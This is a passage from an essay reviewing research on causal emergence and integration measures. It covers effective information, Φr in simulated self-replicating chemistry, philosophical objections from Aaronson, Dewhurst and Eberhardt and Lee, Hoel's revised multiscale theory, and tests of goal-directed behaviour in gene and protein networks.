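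Across 100 runs, Φr showed no overall trend (p = 0.1995). Within runs, it correlated positively with self-replication in 73 cases, and significantly in 54. The 54 is probably too high, because an ordinary correlation test treats every time step as independent, while Pigozzi and Levin report that successive values of Φr depend on one another. The count of 73 avoids this problem because the runs are independent, and chance would rarely produce so many. Φr from the first quarter of a run also predicted later self-replication better than the cluster's composition did. However, the height of a spike in Φr did not correlate significantly with the amount of self-replication.

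The data also pose a technical problem because the calculation takes the logarithm of each molecule type's share of a cluster, which is undefined when the share is zero. The model has 100 types of molecule but at most 80 molecules in a cluster, so at least 20 types are missing from every cluster. The paper does not say what value replaced the zeros.

Pigozzi and Levin then tried to change Φr directly. After each split, they checked every possible addition or removal of one molecule and made the change that raised Φr most. In another set of runs, they made the change that lowered it most.

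| | Φr raised | No intervention | Φr lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of replicators (steps) | 874 | 716 | 559 |
| Share of steps spent replicating | 88% | 88% | 80% |
| Consistency of composition (correlation between steps) | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Time to first replicator | 36 | 37 | 40 |

Raising Φr made replicators last longer and kept their composition more consistent. It did not significantly change the overall share of time spent replicating, although that share rose over the generations. The paper's discussion overstates this result as a higher probability of self-replication. The paper also reports that lowering Φr worsened all four outcomes, but its table shows higher consistency than with no intervention (0.42 against 0.38). The units for time to first replicator are unclear, because the table gives percentages and the caption gives steps. If the percentages are shares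 of a run, replicators first appeared more than a third of the way through, and clusters could not have spent 88 per cent of the run replicating.

Consistency rose whether Pigozzi and Levin raised or lowered Φr, so some of the increase may come simply from adding or removing molecules. They report no runs with random changes, which would show how much. Adding or removing molecules cannot explain all the results, because both sets of runs involved the same kind of intervention, yet replicators lasted much longer when Φr was raised. Choosing molecules by their effect on Φr therefore selects for something that matters to replication.

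Φr itself may not be what prolongs replication. It is calculated from the cluster's composition, which also defines a replicator, so nobody can change Φr without changing the composition. A molecule that raises Φr might also speed up the arrival of molecules the replicator needs, and would then prolong replication whatever its effect on Φr. To isolate the effect of Φr, an experimenter could compare changes that affect Φr differently but have the same effect on these arrival rates and leave the cluster equally close to the replicator's usual composition.

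## Whether the measures show causes or agents at higher scales

The main objection to a gain in effective information (EI) at the macroscale is that it comes from comparing two different experiments, not from anything the macroscale adds. EI gives every state equal weight at the scale being measured. Equal weights on the macrostates are usually unequal weights on the microstates that make them up, so the two measurements usually weight the microstates differently.

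### Giving both scales the same test

In the four-state example, A, B and C each lead at random to A, B or C, and D always stays at D. EI is 0.81 bits, and grouping A, B and C raises it to 1 bit. Making the two macrostates equally likely means starting in D half the time and in the group half the time. An experimenter can do the same without grouping the states by choosing D with probability 1/2 and A, B and C with probability 1/6 each.

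The average output then has the same probabilities as the inputs, so its entropy is 1.79 bits. The outputs of A, B and C each have an entropy of log₂ 3, but together they now have half the weight, so the average entropy of the outputs is 0.5 × log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. The difference is exactly 1 bit, so the gain disappears.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Information, four states (bits) | Information, two states (bits) |
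|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within each row, the two descriptions have the same inputs and carry the same information. The EI gain of 0.19 bits comes from comparing the four-state figure in the top row with the two-state figure in the bottom row.

Aaronson makes this objection with an eight-state system. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 stays where it is. EI is 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit once states 1 to 7 form one macrostate. Aaronson calls this "a normalization issue" and wants the weights on the macrostates to follow from the weights on the microstates. The macroscale can then never carry more information than the microscale, because anyone who knows the exact microstate can work out the macrostate. Aaronson doesn't deny higher-level causes. A reductionist can accept that people scratch their noses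 because they itch while believing that particles and physical laws determine what the nose does.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel (2021) replies that a causal claim at one scale shouldn't depend on details from a lower one. An experimenter testing whether a switch controls a light tries the switch up and down equally often. Under Aaronson's rule, she would have to weight each position by the number of microscopic states that make it up.

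This is a good reason not to take the macroscale's weights from the microscale. But the bottom row of the table starts from equally likely macrostates, as Hoel wants, and the gain still disappears. Hoel correctly objects that this treats the microscale as if it were a macroscale, but an experimenter who can set every microstate is free to choose those weights.

EI gain therefore measures how poorly equal weights suit the detailed description. This can be useful to know, because if an experimenter tests all four states equally often, three quarters of her tests are on states that behave identically. But an EI gain doesn't show that the macroscale has an influence that the microscale lacks. Hoel considers it a more serious weakness that nobody has proved EI to be the best measure of causation.

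### Explanations or powers?

Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether EI gain is causal in the sense that interests philosophers. EI relies on an interventionist idea of causation, in which a cause is something an experimenter could manipulate to change the effect. Dewhurst argues that this idea can be used to identify useful explanations but not to show that a macroscale has new causal powers. Anyone who sets a macrostate must also set some microstate, so any increase in causal power at the macroscale should come with a matching change at the microscale.

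Dewhurst instead compares informative macroscales to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", regularities that let someone describe and predict a system without listing every detail. Whether a macroscale does this is a matter of fact, not just taste, but grouping changes only how the system is described. The journal article that followed, *Causal emergence from effective information* (2021), has the subtitle "Neither causal nor emergent?".

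Hoel agrees that the microscale fixes everything at the macroscale, which narrows the disagreement. His best argument for calling the macroscale a cause uses a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature was necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of its particles was not, because many other arrangements would have produced the same reading. This supports naming the temperature as the cause. It doesn't show that the temperature has any power beyond that of the particles, and Dewhurst could accept it as an explanation.

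### Groups whose members behave differently

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object to the equal weights, which they call "extraneous to the system". They add that setting a macrostate can be ambiguous. For example, the effect of raising total cholesterol on heart disease depends on which kind rises, because HDL cholesterol lowers the rate of the disease and LDL raises it (*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, 2025). Hoel's method averages over the members of a group, but nothing in the system requires that average.

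Eberhardt and Lee also show that grouping states and then looking several steps ahead can give a different answer from looking ahead and then grouping.

A variant of the four-state system has both problems. A and B each lead to A or B with equal probability. C leads to D with probability 0.3, and otherwise to A or B with equal probability. D stays at D. Grouping A, B and C raises EI from 0.69 to 0.76 bits, even though only C can lead to D from within the group. The coarse model uses the group's average probability of moving to D, which is 0.1. Starting from the group, it gives a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 that the system is in D after two steps. The correct average is 0.10, because the system never returns to C.

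In a published report on Eberhardt and Lee, one referee plays down the cholesterol example, arguing that mixing opposite effects should reduce a group's causal power. But the variant shows that EI can rise even when a group's members behave differently. A better defence is to check each grouping against the detailed model and reject any that misdescribes how the system changes over time. Hoel's revised theory includes such a check, and a strict version would reject this grouping.

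The same referee accepts equal weights when the question is about a mechanism rather than what a system actually does. A biologist who wants to know how a gene network behaves in living cells would need to know how often it enters each state.

### Do other measures of causation agree?

Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, asked whether causal emergence was specific to EI. They examined more than a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics, and found that almost all of them combine sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when something other than the cause occurs.

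They applied the measures to a system with 16 states in two groups of eight. The system always moves from one group to the other, so the two-state description is perfectly predictable however noisy the individual states are. They tried weighting the states equally, by how often the system visits them, and by including only states similar to the current one. They found cases of emergence with every combination of measure and weighting except EI weighted by how often the system visits each state, which showed no emergence on average.

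Aaronson's argument covers that exception, because EI with those weights is ordinary mutual information. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information does not measure causation. If each component in a ring copies its neighbour and all of them are already in the same state, nothing varies, so the mutual information is 0, but each component still controls the next.

Another of the measures helps explain the rest of the result. It is the probability of an effect given its cause minus the probability of the effect without that cause. In the original four-state system, A leads to A with probability 1/3, while the other three states lead to A with an average probability of 2/9, so A scores 1/9 as a cause of A. The group scores 1 as a cause of staying in the group, but this effect is easier to produce because it includes ending in A, B or C. A scores 1/3 as a cause of the same effect. Its score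 is below 1 because B and C would also have kept the system in the group, so A was not necessary.

The study therefore shows that emergence doesn't depend entirely on EI's equal weights, as critics had charged. A macrostate can be more necessary for a coarse effect than any single microstate. That doesn't contradict Aaronson, who disputes only that the macroscale carries information the microscale lacks. The 16-state system was designed to have a perfect macroscale, so the result shows that emergence is possible under many measures, but not that it is common in nature. Comolatti and Hoel say that a higher score might mean more causal work, more information or more explanation, depending on the measure, so Dewhurst's question remains open.

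### Sharing the credit among scales

The original theory picks out one best scale, whereas Hoel's revised theory, published in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*, assigns causal contributions to several. For example, a computer's circuits, machine code and operating system each seem to matter to how it works. In the version closest to the earlier theory, a scale's score is its effectiveness, or EI divided by log₂ N. The calculation follows a path from the microscale to coarser and coarser groupings, and each step's contribution is the amount by which it raises the score.

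| Description of the four-state system | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| A and B grouped | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C grouped | 1.00 | 0.42 |

In the revised theory, the microscale still contributes some of the causation, whereas the original theory could exclude it altogether. Hoel calls a system more complex when the gains in causation are spread more evenly along the path from the microscale to higher scales.

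Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, consider every possible grouping of a system's states instead of one path through the groupings. A system of eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. Each grouping gets credit for how far its score exceeds the best score of any finer grouping within it, and most get none. In a five-state example with 52 groupings, only the microscale and four others contribute. Jansma and Hoel also designed systems in which only one macroscale contributes.

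The contributions can add up to more than 1, the maximum score for any scale, so they are not shares of a fixed total. In the four-state system, each of the three ways to pair two of A, B and C gets 0.17, and the contributions add up to 1.35. Jansma and Hoel also dropped the check for groupings that misdescribe the system's behaviour, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results.

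In *I figured out how to engineer emergence*, Hoel says that the revised theory negates older criticisms. The main support is a system with eight states in two groups of four, which moves at random within the group it starts in. The macroscale's weights follow from the microscale's, as Aaronson asked. Both scales have 1 bit of EI, so EI does not increase, but the revised score rises from 0.33 at the microscale to 1 at the macroscale.

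The score rises only because it divides the 1 bit by log₂ 8 = 3 before grouping and by log₂ 2 = 1 afterwards. More generally, when the weights match at both scales, this score can rise only because the maximum possible information falls. The revision therefore removes the objection about weights but raises one about size. Hoel can fairly say that the coarse description uses all of its capacity, but this makes it an efficient description, much like Dewhurst's real patterns, and doesn't give it more information about the future.

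The choice of score therefore affects whether a system counts as emergent. In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define emergence as an improvement in a chosen property under a chosen grouping. In one example, they reduced two 450-node networks to nine groups each. Three measures of connectivity all rose in one network and all fell in the other.

Neither Hoel's paper nor Jansma and Hoel's recalculates the mouse, yeast or protein results. Both use model systems, with at most 40 states in Jansma and Hoel's paper. The revised score is effectiveness, which rose from 0.56 to 0.70 in the mouse results, so the published figures allow a partial calculation, but they don't show how much each intermediate scale contributed. In the protein networks, grouping could add at most 0.23 to the average score in bacteria and 0.28 in eukaryotes. Eukaryotes could therefore show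 more emergence, but these limits don't show how much there is.

### From integration to selves

Levin's argument about agency relies on Φr instead of EI gain. Pigozzi and Levin write that they use Φr to measure "selfhood" or agent integration, not as a hallmark of consciousness. They give the example of ants from one colony, which coordinate through pheromones and so should have a higher Φr as a group than ants from different colonies. They also cite evidence that Φr captures reduced awareness in patients, so its link to consciousness research remains close.

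Levin proposed in 2019 that the size of an agent's goals determines its border. On this view, cells that work together towards an anatomical goal form a larger self than any one cell does alone. Pigozzi and Levin compare trained artificial agents to such cells. They suggest that the agents form selves by settling into a state they prefer, and that Φr may be detecting this. They add that their results cannot show whether causal emergence drives learning.

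In *AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (2025), Etcheverry, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, including Levin, define a goal as a steady state that a system expends effort to reach despite interventions or barriers. They say that this does not imply purpose. In 30 published models of gene, protein and metabolic networks, a search algorithm that generates its own varied targets found many more steady states than random screening did. The researchers then added noise, pushed the networks off course and put barriers in their way, and the networks still reached some of the steady states consistently.

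These tests give evidence of robustness. A ball in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, so whether the networks pursue goals depends largely on whether they expend effort to reach them. The tests record whether a network reaches its goal but don't measure effort. Etcheverry and colleagues also describe the spaces in which the networks pursue goals as dependent on the observer.

Integration, as measured by Φr, and goals do not always occur together. The two coins that keep matching have a synergy of 1 bit but no preferred state. A network that has settled into a steady state has a Φr of 0 because its activity no longer varies, even though it has reached a goal by this definition. Similarly, if a system moves to the same goal state from every starting point in a single step, its EI is 0 at every scale. To connect integration with goals, researchers would need to test whether networks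 with a higher Φr are better at reaching their steady states after a disturbance.

Jansma and Hoel also apply Hoel's revised theory to agency, proposing that human freedom requires the psychological scale to contribute to how the brain and body work. They have not calculated that contribution for any brain.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Talk of emergence in this research combines four claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

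| Claim | Relevant results | An advocate's conclusion | A sceptic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coarse description is informative | EI gain in mouse, yeast and protein networks | Some groupings reveal structure that the full detail hides | With matching inputs, the detailed description is at least as informative |
| The whole predicts its future in ways its parts do not | Φr in conditioned gene networks, trained agents and simulated chemistry | Learning and self-replication go with greater integration | Prediction is not control, and the figures depend on how researchers split the system |
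| Intervening at the higher scale works better | Control of cell voltage, the Foxc1_2 prediction and changes to Φr in simulated chemistry | Macroscales show experimenters where to intervene | None of these results compares the two scales at equal effort |
| The system pursues goals | Steady states that networks reach despite disturbances | Simple goals exist in systems without brains | Stable states explain the same behaviour |

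The claim about intervention matters most to medicine and is the easiest to test. Cell voltage is a macroscale control, but its usefulness does not depend on an EI calculation. The other two results do not involve setting a macroscale variable, because Foxc1_2 is a single element of the mouse model, and in the chemistry simulation Pigozzi and Levin added or removed one molecule at a time. A direct test would give two teams the same target state and number of manipulations, with one team setting macroscale variables chosen by EI and the other setting individual genes. If the first team succeeded more often, that would show that macroscale interventions are useful in practice, although Dewhurst could still say that both teams were intervening on the same molecules.

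The test for describing a network as having goals is whether the description leads to predictions that a list of the network's stable states does not. Etcheverry and colleagues hope that viewing networks as goal-seeking will lead to drug treatments that redirect a network by stimulating it, without rewiring it. If such treatments worked, an advocate would have a practical reason to keep describing networks this way. A sceptic would ask whether an engineer who knew only the network's equations and stable states would have found the same treatments.
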